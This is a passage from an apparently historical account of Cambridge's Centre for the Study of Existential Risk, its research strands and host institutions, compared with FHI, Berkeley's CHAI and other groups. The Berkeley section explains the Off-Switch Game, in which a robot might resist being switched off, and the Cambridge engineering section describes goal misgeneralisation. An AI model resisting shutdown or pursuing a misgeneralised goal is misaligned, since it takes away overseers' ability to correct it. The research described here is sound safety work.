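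2. **First scoring.** The organisers merged duplicates and sent round 70 anonymous summaries. Each participant scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for its suitability, a mixture of plausibility, novelty and possible effect on society over the next 20 years or so. They also said whether they had heard of it before.
3. **Standardising.** Some people give high scores to everything, so the organisers converted each score x to z = (x − m) / s, where m is the average of that person's scores and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary.
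4. **Shortlisting.** The organisers ranked the issues by their average z. Participants could rescue any that were about to drop out, and they rescued two. With another that joined later, 34 issues went forward.
5. **Investigating.** Each participant looked into three or four issues, generally outside their own expertise, so that two or three people had studied each issue besides whoever had proposed it.
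6. **Second scoring.** At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the participants discussed the issues one by one and then scored them again in private.
7. **Final list.** The participants discussed the top 20. They merged one issue into another, which let in the 21st, and voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which they thought fell outside biological engineering.

Suppose one participant's scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 100, and another's average 300 with a standard deviation of 200. If the first gives an issue 800 and the second gives it 500, standardising turns both scores into 1, because each is one standard deviation above that participant's own average.

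The final list has five issues for the next five years, ten for the five years after that, and five for later. The nearest issues include military funding and the gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. The American defence research agency DARPA provided almost 60 per cent of the country's spending on synthetic biology in 2014, and Wintle and colleagues warn that defensive research can create the capabilities it is meant to counter. A more distant issue is the "genetic firewall", a rewritten genetic code that stops an engineered microbe from exchanging working genes with natural ones. The firewall protects the microbe from viruses but might also let it grow unchecked if it escaped.

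Many of the 20 issues are opportunities as much as risks, including better photosynthesis in rice and vaccines grown in tobacco plants, and few look at all likely to end humanity. The participants were choosing issues that might greatly affect society, which is a much lower standard. Requiring novelty also lowers the scores of familiar dangers, however serious they are.

Averaging creates a subtler problem in a search for extreme risks. If four participants give an issue a z-score of −0.5 and a fifth gives it 2, its average is 0 and it ranks somewhere in the middle. That is sensible if the fifth person is wrong, but not if they alone have understood the danger. The chance to rescue issues helps a little.

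Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of issues was inherently subjective and that all the participants worked in Britain or the United States. They mention that an earlier scan for conservationists had identified gene editing as a way to control invasive species shortly before interest in it took off, but they claim no credit for that interest. To judge whether such scans work, we would also need to know how many flagged issues came to nothing.

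### Putting a value on prevention

The evaluation strand asked how much effort extreme risks deserve compared with other problems. Governments often answer such questions with cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the expected gains and losses of a policy in money and gives less weight to those in the distant future. At a discount rate of r a year, a loss of L in t years counts today as

L / (1 + r)^t

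At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss of £1 trillion in 200 years is valued at about £2.7 billion today, so a government following the formula would spend very little to prevent it. CSER wanted a researcher to find out where this kind of analysis fails for extreme risks and to develop a better version. CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) added population ethics and the problem of weighing tiny probabilities against enormous payoffs to the research topics.

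Any such calculation also needs a probability, which can't be estimated from past cases because humanity has never gone extinct. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods used to quantify existential hazards and assessed their quality. Their review was useful groundwork for a field that quotes such numbers freely, but it fell some way short of a new form of cost-benefit analysis. By the time the project's book, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, came out in 2024, Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek were proposing an approach based on the idea of a social contract. This strand of the research seems to have moved away from what CSER had advertised for.

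### The culture of science

CSER's advert for the post on the culture of science, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, starts from the hypothesis that this culture is badly adapted to managing extreme risks over the long term. The researcher would consider "tweaking" scientific practice to suit that task. Topics included the precautionary principle and the case for letting scientists pursue several rival approaches at once.

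Currie's argument about creativity and incentives belongs to this strand. *In Defence of Story-Telling*, which he wrote with the philosopher Kim Sterelny, argues that narratives are central to the success of researchers who reconstruct the past, because a narrative traces how one cause led to the next. The paper is about history rather than existential risk, but researchers in both fields study events they can't test by experiment, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs or of humanity.

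The comparison is limited because researchers can check a story about the dinosaurs against rocks and fossils, but have no such evidence for a story about a future catastrophe. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about film plots also applies here, since people may believe a good story more than they should. Narratives might help CSER think of scenarios, but they can't show which ones are likely.

### Decision theory and AI

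Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that people tend to assume machines will think as we do, which could be dangerous if machines work on different principles. CSER's researchers wanted to replace such intuitions with a mathematical framework in which they could prove things. In *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"*, Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) add that philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists already use decision theory, which made it a good subject around which to build the mixed community Price wanted.

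The strand's first workshop took place at Trinity College in July 2017. DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists ten speakers, among them a researcher from Google DeepMind. One talk concerned a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has already put £1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you also to take a second box containing £1,000. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box get £990,000 on average, while those who take both get £11,000:

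0.99 × £1,000,000 = £990,000

0.01 × £1,000,000 + £1,000 = £11,000

Evidential decision theorists favour taking only the closed box because they treat your choice as evidence of what is in it. Causal decision theorists reply that your choice can't change what is already there, so taking both boxes always leaves you £1,000 better off.

People rarely meet such predictors. A computer program might meet them more often, because anyone with a copy can run it and see what it does. The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued at the workshop that realistic cases are rare and that we can often deal with them without choosing between the theories. Ramana Kumar, presenting joint work with Daniel Kokotajlo, distinguished two questions that decision theorists can work on: which norms govern rational choice, and which procedure we should install in our machines and institutions. He said that neither theory was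 a good answer to the second. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn examined several arguments that decision theory might have little relevance to AI's future.

The published work was even further from engineering. One paper that the foundation lists as a result of the project concerns the claim that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Some philosophers say that while you are still deciding whether to accept a job, you can't hold a meaningful belief that you are 70 per cent likely to accept. According to the paper, this claim has a valid core, and some of the dispute comes from terminology. The question also arises for a machine that has to predict a world containing its own future actions, but getting from this result to a safer machine would take many more steps.

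### Responsible innovation

The last of the five strands asked how to encourage people who develop powerful technologies to take responsibility for the risks without discouraging innovation. CSER planned to study past cases of technology governance and different forms of regulation. One paper on the foundation's list fits this plan, as it deals with patent systems as a place where people have fought over the moral and economic effects of new biotechnologies.

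Price told the foundation he thought responsible behaviour might spread through peer pressure. He said technologists want their peers' approval, like everyone else, so a community can nudge them into doing the right thing by praising careful laboratories and stigmatising careless ones. He gave the example of Uber, which had just received what he called a very big nudge from the authorities in London.

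Rhodes hoped for something similar in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and its members review scientific developments only every five years, while gene-editing techniques can change within a year or two. She thought much depended on scientists themselves upholding the norm against misuse.

Rees was much gloomier. He thought enforcing rules on biotechnology worldwide would be as hopeless as enforcing the drug laws, because the equipment is small and many university and industrial laboratories have it. His worst nightmare was a fanatic who believed there were too many people. Social pressure can work on companies and on scientists with careers to protect, but such a fanatic doesn't want the approval of either. This strand could therefore reduce the risk of carelessness but do little about the danger Rees feared most.

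### Work that other grants paid for

Ó hÉigeartaigh described the Templeton project as the core of a larger set of projects. By the time of his interview, other funders were paying for specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy, who applied the general methods to particular cases.

In synthetic biology, gene drives show why general methods might be useful. Rhodes pointed out that the rules for genetically modified organisms assume the organisms won't spread far by themselves, whereas a gene drive is meant to spread and may be impossible to reverse. Price doubted that even a terrible engineered disease would wipe out humanity. He thought an existential biological threat would probably have to attack something everyone depends on, such as every species of grass.

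A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change keeps going by itself. Rees gave the example of Greenland's ice cap, which might start to melt unstoppably if the world warms by much more than two degrees, eventually raising the sea by five to seven metres. Price said that most climate modelling concentrates on the most likely outcomes, so CSER's project looked for the unlikely ones that would push the climate past a tipping point.

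*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that surveys security threats from AI and proposes ways to reduce them, is the best-known result for AI policy. The University of Cambridge credits it to structured expert elicitation, a family of methods for consulting experts while controlling for their biases. A technique that CSER's researchers knew from conservation had become useful for AI, which was the kind of transfer the general programme was meant to achieve.

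### Talking to governments and AI researchers

CSER began public outreach before it had any research to report. At a public lecture in February 2014, the three founders presented "surviving the 21st century" as humanity's greatest challenge and promised enormous benefits if people handled technology well.

A workshop in Berlin later that year had a narrower purpose. Price wrote for the Centre for Science and Policy that one of CSER's main aims for 2014 was to build connections with policy makers and scientific networks across the European Union. Kenan Poleo, a policy fellow at the Centre for Science and Policy, put CSER in touch with the Foreign Office's Science and Innovation Network. According to Price, the network took part in the Berlin workshop on extreme technological risks, invited some of the participants to its own event on biotechnology, and helped CSER to work with the German government.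 He called both events a great success, though he was writing for the organisation that had made the introduction.

The January 2015 conference with the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers, policy makers and specialists in the wider effects of technology. The organisers kept journalists away so that people could speak openly, a sharp change from the publicity campaign of 2012. Thousands of researchers later signed the conference's open letter, which called for work on the benefits and dangers of AI as well as on making it more capable.

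CSER then took the subject to the main machine-learning conferences, where Ó hÉigeartaigh found that many researchers were already thinking about these questions. In 2017 it contributed scenarios to a workshop that Tallinn helped to organise in America, where a red team acted out ways AI might go wrong and a blue team tried to stop them. CSER had no computer scientists on its staff, but it could bring computer scientists and policy makers together. These meetings probably gave it more influence on AI than its early papers did.

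### What CRASSH could have influenced

CRASSH did not choose CSER's original subjects. The university announced them nine months before CRASSH became the host, and the founders applied to the European Research Council seven months before CRASSH took on that role. CRASSH might in theory have advised the founders informally, but the application was probably due less than seven weeks after the announcement, and there is no record that CRASSH was involved in the announcement or the application.

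However, the order of events does not rule out CRASSH's influence on later decisions. In August 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh still described the timeline of the research programmes as uncertain. By 2015, CSER had dropped nanotechnology from its list of dangers and added geoengineering, virus research, systemic risks and biodiversity. CRASSH could have influenced these changes, but CSER's advisers better explain at least one of them, the addition of biodiversity, which was Sutherland's subject and one of Dasgupta's.

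The strands of the programme also have sources outside CRASSH.

| Strand | Where it came from | Connection before August 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Sutherland's work in conservation | Method published in 2011; Sutherland an adviser by December 2012 |
| Evaluation | Dasgupta's economics | Dasgupta on the European application, January 2013 |
| Culture of science | Price's interest in scientific reputation | Price following cold fusion from late 2011 |
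| Responsible innovation | Doubleday and the Centre for Science and Policy | Doubleday an adviser by December 2012 |
| Decision theory and AI | Price and Liu | Unclear; Liu arrived in 2015 |

Few of the programme's methods came from CRASSH either. Its signature technique came from conservation science. The work on scientific culture was the most obviously humanistic strand, and its researcher had a desk at CRASSH, but CSER advertised the post as paired with the Department of History and Philosophy of Science.

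CRASSH more plausibly influenced the weight that CSER gave to ethics and governance. Of the three research posts advertised in the autumn of 2015, only the one on responsible innovation listed any technological fields among the relevant disciplines, and it listed them last. That emphasis would have seemed normal at a humanities centre. But three of the four leaders of the European application were philosophers or economists, so the founders already leaned this way before they had a host. CRASSH may have made it easier for them to continue.

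It is harder to say why CSER did so little technical AI work. CSER was open to such work in the spring of 2015, when a notice from Long Now, an American foundation that promotes long-term thinking, listed AI safety among the additional subjects for which CSER might hire. But CRASSH had nobody to supervise a computer scientist and no machine-learning group nearby that might have suggested a project. If this held the work back, any host without engineers would have had the same effect. Any delay was also short, because by the end of 2015 CSER's founders had found another place for AI.

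### How the AI work passed to CFI

CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) announced that the new centre would stand alone but work with CSER and the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint Oxford-Cambridge venture under Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh. So CSER's AI work was spreading across several organisations before most of its first researchers had started.

CFI's question was broader than CSER's. Price explained the difference to the Templeton World Charity Foundation by comparing AI to a self-driving car. We want a car to take us safely from A to B, and we want AI to be safe too, but with AI "we don't know where B is". CFI would therefore study which futures are possible and how to choose between them, as well as what might go wrong. This suited his view that AI could turn out either very well or very badly. The broader question also made it easier to invite computer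 scientists, who had less reason to object to a centre for the future of their subject than to one for the study of extinction.

The work on decision theory, for example, shifted from CSER towards CFI. It began with CSER's grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and CFI, CSER and a centre for mathematical philosophy in Munich ran its workshops jointly. Further meetings followed in Munich in 2018 and Canberra in 2019, but the pandemic stopped a fourth, planned for Beijing. When Liu and colleagues introduced a collection of papers from the series in 2021, they still thanked the foundation for the original grant, but Liu and Price both gave CFI as their address.

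CSER kept some of its work on AI. Its *Six Month Report* (2019) lists AI as one of four research areas, alongside biological risks, the global environment and general work on managing extreme risks.

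## What other university homes show about the effect of the host

Several groups have studied the same dangers as CSER from other parts of a university, so we can compare them with it, although we can't know how CSER's early years would have gone with a different host. FHI belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, developed among computer scientists, and an AI safety group formed in Cambridge's engineering department in 2021. CSER itself left CRASSH after some years, so we can also compare the centre before and after the move.

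### FHI in a philosophy faculty

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience, founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project. The Faculty of Philosophy housed it but wasn't one of its main funders. Sandberg (2024) reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that 60 per cent of FHI's money up to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary body endowed by the computing entrepreneur James Martin. The reinsurer Amlin and private donors each provided about a fifth. Sandberg, who joined FHI in 2006, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

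The host seems to have influenced FHI's early research. In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. Academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, which narrowed the choice of recruits. FHI produced 40 journal papers in its first 20 months, but Sandberg thinks a fair number of them may have been written to satisfy the grants rather than to address the questions FHI cared about. The grants and the faculty both encouraged work that other academics would recognise, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the faculty.

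The faculty did not prevent FHI from doing technical work on AI. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). While he was writing it, FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Some AI practitioners doubted that the subject had any real science in it, and FHI's researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences. Ough's journalistic history, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (November 2024), counts them among the first people to do empirical work on making AI systems behave as intended.

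FHI also had a humanities host, yet it hired technical researchers before CSER existed. This weakens the case for blaming CRASSH for CSER's lack of computer scientists. FHI had a full-time director who was working on AI himself, which CSER lacked. CSER's money also came with a programme in which philosophy and social science were prominent.

### How the arrangement in Oxford ended

FHI's troubles grew with its income. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and promised much more in 2018. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the second gift, of £13.3 million, as the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. The donors committed £6 million of it up front and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. At its peak FHI had about 40 staff. Ough writes that by then it was larger than the faculty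 that housed it, and that most of its staff weren't philosophers.

In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), according to Sandberg. A large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds within the Faculty of Philosophy".

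FHI's staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and they jokingly named that amount of effort "the Oxford". During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay to expand an FHI researcher's COVID-19 forecasts, but accepting the money was too difficult, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. Sandberg also says it was nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty.

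The last complaint matters most for CSER. CRASSH had no discipline of its own that a senior scientist would have had to fit, so in principle it could have avoided the problem. But CSER hired mostly postdoctoral researchers at CRASSH, and its academic director already had a chair in philosophy, so it never tested whether CRASSH could have found a permanent place for a senior scientist.

Some of FHI's own people thought it was partly responsible for its poor relations with the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time there FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university rebuked staff for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter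 that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI didn't put enough effort into university politics to form a stable relationship with its faculty.

The university has said very little about the closure. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research", had decided to close FHI after doing so, and recognised FHI's important contribution to the field. The university gave Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, a different statement, in which it called the decision difficult. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university repeated the first statement. It did not address the complaints about hiring and fundraising in either statement.

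Bostrom says Oxford told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He also asked whether the closure had to do with a racist email he had written in 1996, and Oxford told him that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted his account. After the email became public in January 2023, the university suspended him, investigated, and concluded that August that he wasn't a racist and that his apology was sincere.

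The best argument that CSER was lucky to avoid a philosophy faculty came from Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI. He told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A host meant to mix disciplines should mind this difference less. But CRASSH never had to manage forty of CSER's people or a gift much larger than its other income. FHI got on well enough with its faculty for more than ten years while it was about the size CSER was at CRASSH.

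The Global Priorities Institute, which philosophers founded at Oxford in 2018, shows that the Faculty of Philosophy could work with people who studied humanity's long-term future. Like FHI, it dealt with the faculty's bureaucracy, and Ough thought it had survived because it was less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. That explanation looks weaker now, because the institute closed at the end of July 2025. The institute's account of its history doesn't include a reason for the closure, so we can't tell whether the faculty was involved. Even while the institute was open, it was only a partial test of the faculty, because its staff worked on philosophy, economics and psychology, and most of them were much closer to the faculty's own subject than FHI's biologists and programmers were.

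### A computer science home at Berkeley

Stuart Russell, one of CSER's advisers, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. His colleagues there were mainly computer scientists, and the centre's early research shows the strengths of such a host.

Take the problem that Price borrowed from Russell, of the cleaning robot that resists being switched off because it can't clean without power. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell turned it into a small mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot has three options:

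1. It can act at once, which has an expected value of E[U].
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The person lets it go ahead if U is positive and switches it off otherwise, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)].

Because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10:

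Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The argument depends on the person making the right decision. Waiting is worth less if people often switch off robots that are doing something useful, and a robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting. The model therefore gives designers a property to aim for, but no method for building it into a real system.

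The mathematics is simple decision theory, which a philosopher could have done. One of CSER's strands was on decision theory, but it produced work on whether people can predict their own choices, while Berkeley's researchers went on to build and train systems. A computer science department has doctoral students who can turn such a model into programs, and professors who can supervise them. FHI had to create something similar, and in 2018 it began funding doctoral students in other Oxford departments, including engineering and computer science.

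Russell was well known enough to attract students and money almost anywhere, so not all the credit belongs to the department. Berkeley also had some ties to Cambridge. When Ó hÉigeartaigh announced CFI, he said it had been developed at CSER, with partner groups under Bostrom, Russell and Murray Shanahan. A philosopher at a humanities centre had therefore helped to bring Russell money for AI research before the Berkeley centre opened.

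### AI safety in Cambridge's engineering department

Cambridge acquired a technical AI safety group in 2021, when David Krueger became an assistant professor in the Department of Engineering. He had trained in Montreal in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and his group studied how deep learning systems go wrong. In a 2022 paper on what they called goal misgeneralisation, Lauro Langosco, Krueger and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program often ran skilfully past it to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which in training had always coincided with collecting the coin.

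One might have expected this kind of research from CSER if Engineering had hosted it. But Krueger's group started eight years after CSER went to CRASSH, when far more students and funders were interested in AI safety. In 2013 Engineering had no such group for CSER to join.

Krueger was appointed to a post in Engineering, and his connection with CSER seems to have been loose. He does not appear in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, an undated list kept by the Centre for Science and Policy, although it includes several people who were only research affiliates of CSER. The list is incomplete, so it can't rule out collaboration, but it does not support the idea that Cambridge's technical safety research grew out of CSER. An engineering home did not guarantee permanence either, since Krueger left for the University of Montreal in 2024.

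### What the cases have in common

| Group | University home | Founders' fields | Main money | Research | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Philosophy | Oxford Martin School, then Open Philanthropy | Existential risk, AI safety and governance, biosecurity | Closed April 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Philosophy | Philanthropic grants | Ethics of the long-term future, economics, psychology | Closed July 2025 |
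| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Computer science, Berkeley | Computer science | Open Philanthropy at the start | Technical AI safety | Outlived FHI |
| Krueger's group | Engineering, Cambridge | Machine learning | University post and research grants | Technical AI safety | Krueger left in 2024 |
| CSER | CRASSH, later the School of Arts and Humanities | Philosophy, astronomy, software | Templeton World Charity Foundation, then a mixture | General methods, biology, environment, AI policy | In a larger institute since 2023 |

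Computer scientists founded the two groups with technical homes, and both groups did technical research. Philosophers founded the two Oxford institutes, and a philosopher did most of the work of setting up CSER. If people usually build centres in their own part of a university, the founder's field explains the research just as well as the host does. More cases with the same pattern wouldn't help us separate the two explanations. We would need cases where the founder's field differs from the host's, such as a philosopher's centre in a computer science department.

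The groups' funding and starting dates differ too. Russell started with several million dollars in 2016, when AI was attracting wide interest, while CSER started with £60,000 and no staff in 2013. The five cases also aren't independent, because the groups influenced one another. FHI helped to set up CSER, and Bostrom and Russell both advised it.

Groups that changed their home while keeping their people are more informative. FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions and has had great success since. He is hardly neutral, but the example suggests that the faculty was holding back work that people outside wanted to pay for. FHI itself discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics but, unlike CSER, it never moved, and staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the plan.

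### CSER after CRASSH

CSER had left CRASSH by 2021, when CRASSH, in its twentieth anniversary year, cited it as an idea that had grown into an independent centre. The exact date is harder to establish. CRASSH described CSER as a centre within CRASSH in 2015. CRASSH's undated page *About CSER* calls it a centre "within the University of Cambridge" and links to CSER's own website.

CRASSH's *Haydn Belfield* lists Belfield as CSER's academic project administrator from January 2017 to June 2018. He kept working for CSER after that, so a reasonable guess is that CSER's staff stopped belonging to CRASSH in mid-2018. But CSaP lists him as an academic project manager, so CRASSH's entry may end in June 2018 only because he changed roles.

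Neither CSER nor CRASSH seems to have explained why CSER left. CSER had probably outgrown the arrangement. It had eight researchers by the summer of 2016 and later described a full-time team of fourteen. CRASSH was set up to start projects rather than keep them, so a departure was a success for it. Oxford's philosophy faculty had no such tradition. FHI's staff thought about leaving the university altogether but valued its name too much, and they had no obvious next home inside it. The expectation that projects would move on may be the most useful thing CRASSH offered CSER, although the founders are unlikely to have been thinking about how to leave in 2013.

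CSER's research didn't change direction sharply when it moved, which suggests that CRASSH hadn't been holding it to the humanities. CSER did add scientists over time. Of the four philosophers it had hired by 2016, only SJ Beard is among the eighteen people on CSaP's list. The newer people include John Burden, a computer scientist, and Lara Mani, who studies volcanoes. But CSER's grants had also changed, so the new host may not explain the difference. The list also includes Sam Weiss Evans, a visiting fellow of CRASSH, so the two centres were still connected.

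Since November 2023 CSER has been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* places the new institute in the School of Arts and Humanities, under the philosopher Stephen Cave. So CSER was still based in the humanities ten years after it was first housed there, at a time when governments were holding summits on existential risk from AI and CSER can hardly have lacked scientific contacts.

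The third centre, Anna Korhonen's Centre for Human-Inspired AI, is one of the mismatched cases that the table lacks. It develops AI, including language processing, computer vision and robotics, and some of its work is on making AI safer. It shows that computer scientists can do technical research under a humanities school when they have the people and the money. But the centre was already established when it joined, so it can't show what would have happened in 2013.

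CSER's director by then was Matthew Connelly, a historian who had arrived from Columbia University that summer. He was planning a history of the end of the world and wanted to use machine learning to study declassified government documents. None of CSER's first eight researchers during its years at CRASSH was a historian. Connelly became director only after CSER had left CRASSH, in a post that the Future of Life Institute helped to fund.

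In 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity still listed all three centres, and offered master's and doctoral programmes. The teaching began with CFI, whose master's course in AI ethics was entering its fourth year when the institute opened. Posts have changed too. CSaP once listed Charlotte Hammer as a research affiliate of CSER, and later listed her as Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience, working on health security. An assistant professor at Cambridge normally holds a university post that can become permanent after probation, unlike a researcher whose job ends with a grant.

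FHI, by contrast, used contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 per cent of them, which Sandberg defends as a way to take chances on unusual people. That may be good for finding talent, but it trains successors poorly, a problem O'Connor identified in risky research generally. CSER looks more like an ordinary department because it teaches and has an assistant professorship, but it added both only after leaving CRASSH.

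### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, which attacked the founding ideas of existential risk studies. They argued that the field had come to depend on a "techno-utopian approach", which combined transhumanism with the ethical views that we should maximise total welfare and that the far future matters most. Few people hold all three views, but the views affect what the field counts as a disaster. If an existential risk is anything that permanently reduces humanity's potential, and that potential means vast numbers of people spread across space, then a peaceful civilisation that stays on Earth could count as a catastrophe.

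Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how humanity might go extinct separately from the ethics of why extinction would be bad. They also thought the field focused too much on hazards, such as a particular virus, and too little on what makes societies vulnerable to them. Because preventing extinction could seem to justify extreme measures, including mass surveillance, they wanted far more people to have a say in which risks to take.

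The obvious reply is that you don't need to be a transhumanist to want to prevent a pandemic, and most of CSER's practical research would still make sense if nobody held techno-utopian views. Leaving these decisions to democratic discussion is also difficult because future people can't take part. The argument about definitions is stronger, but it applies more to Bostrom than to CSER's founders, whose working definition did not mention lost potential.

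Kemp worked at CSER and had a background in political economy and international relations. The centre's many lawyers, political scientists and philosophers of science may have made this kind of dissent easier, since they are used to asking who gains from a definition. CSER also seems to have kept Kemp on. CSaP's list names him as a research associate and dates from after both Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes had stopped running the centre, so probably from after the paper came out.

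But Cremer was at FHI, in the philosophy faculty, so the paper came as much from Oxford as from Cambridge. Philosophers and economists at the Global Priorities Institute also published dissent, though they questioned the field's reasoning rather than its politics. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Teruji Thomas challenged an idea that Bostrom and Sandberg had helped to develop, that our record of past disasters misleads us because nobody survives to record the worst ones. In another of the institute's papers, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argued that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. A social science setting may therefore have more effect on which criticisms people make than on whether they make any.

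Cremer and Kemp were more worried about funders than about hosts. They wrote that some scholars in the field had tried to stop their paper, largely because they feared offending the people who paid for the research. CSER depended on some of the same circle of funders. By June 2022 it had received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum, and much of that fund's money comes from Tallinn.
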